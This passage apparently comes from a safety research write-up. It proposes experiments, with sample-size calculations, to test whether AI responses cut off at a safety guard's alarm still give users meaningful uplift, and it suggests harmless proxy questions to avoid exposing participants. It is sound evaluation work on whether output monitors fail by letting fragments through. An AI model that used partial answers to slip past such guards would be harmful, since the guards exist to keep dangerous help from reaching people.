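A direct test would compare a group with the internet only, a group with complete answers, and a group with answers cut off at the guard's alarm. If fragments gave half of the 13.5-point gain that Hong and colleagues saw in cell culture, a laboratory trial would need about 830 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than ten times the size of the groups in their trial.

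Computer-based tasks are more practical. If complete AI responses raised participants' accuracy from 5% to 17% and fragments gave half of that gain, about 320 independent answers per group would be enough to detect the fragments' effect. Each participant can answer many questions, but answers from the same person are related, so the study would need more than 320. To avoid showing anyone dangerous text, researchers could use harmless questions of similar difficulty and cut the AI's responses off at different points. Asking participants for their best guess after each sentence would also show which sentence made the difference, and for whom.
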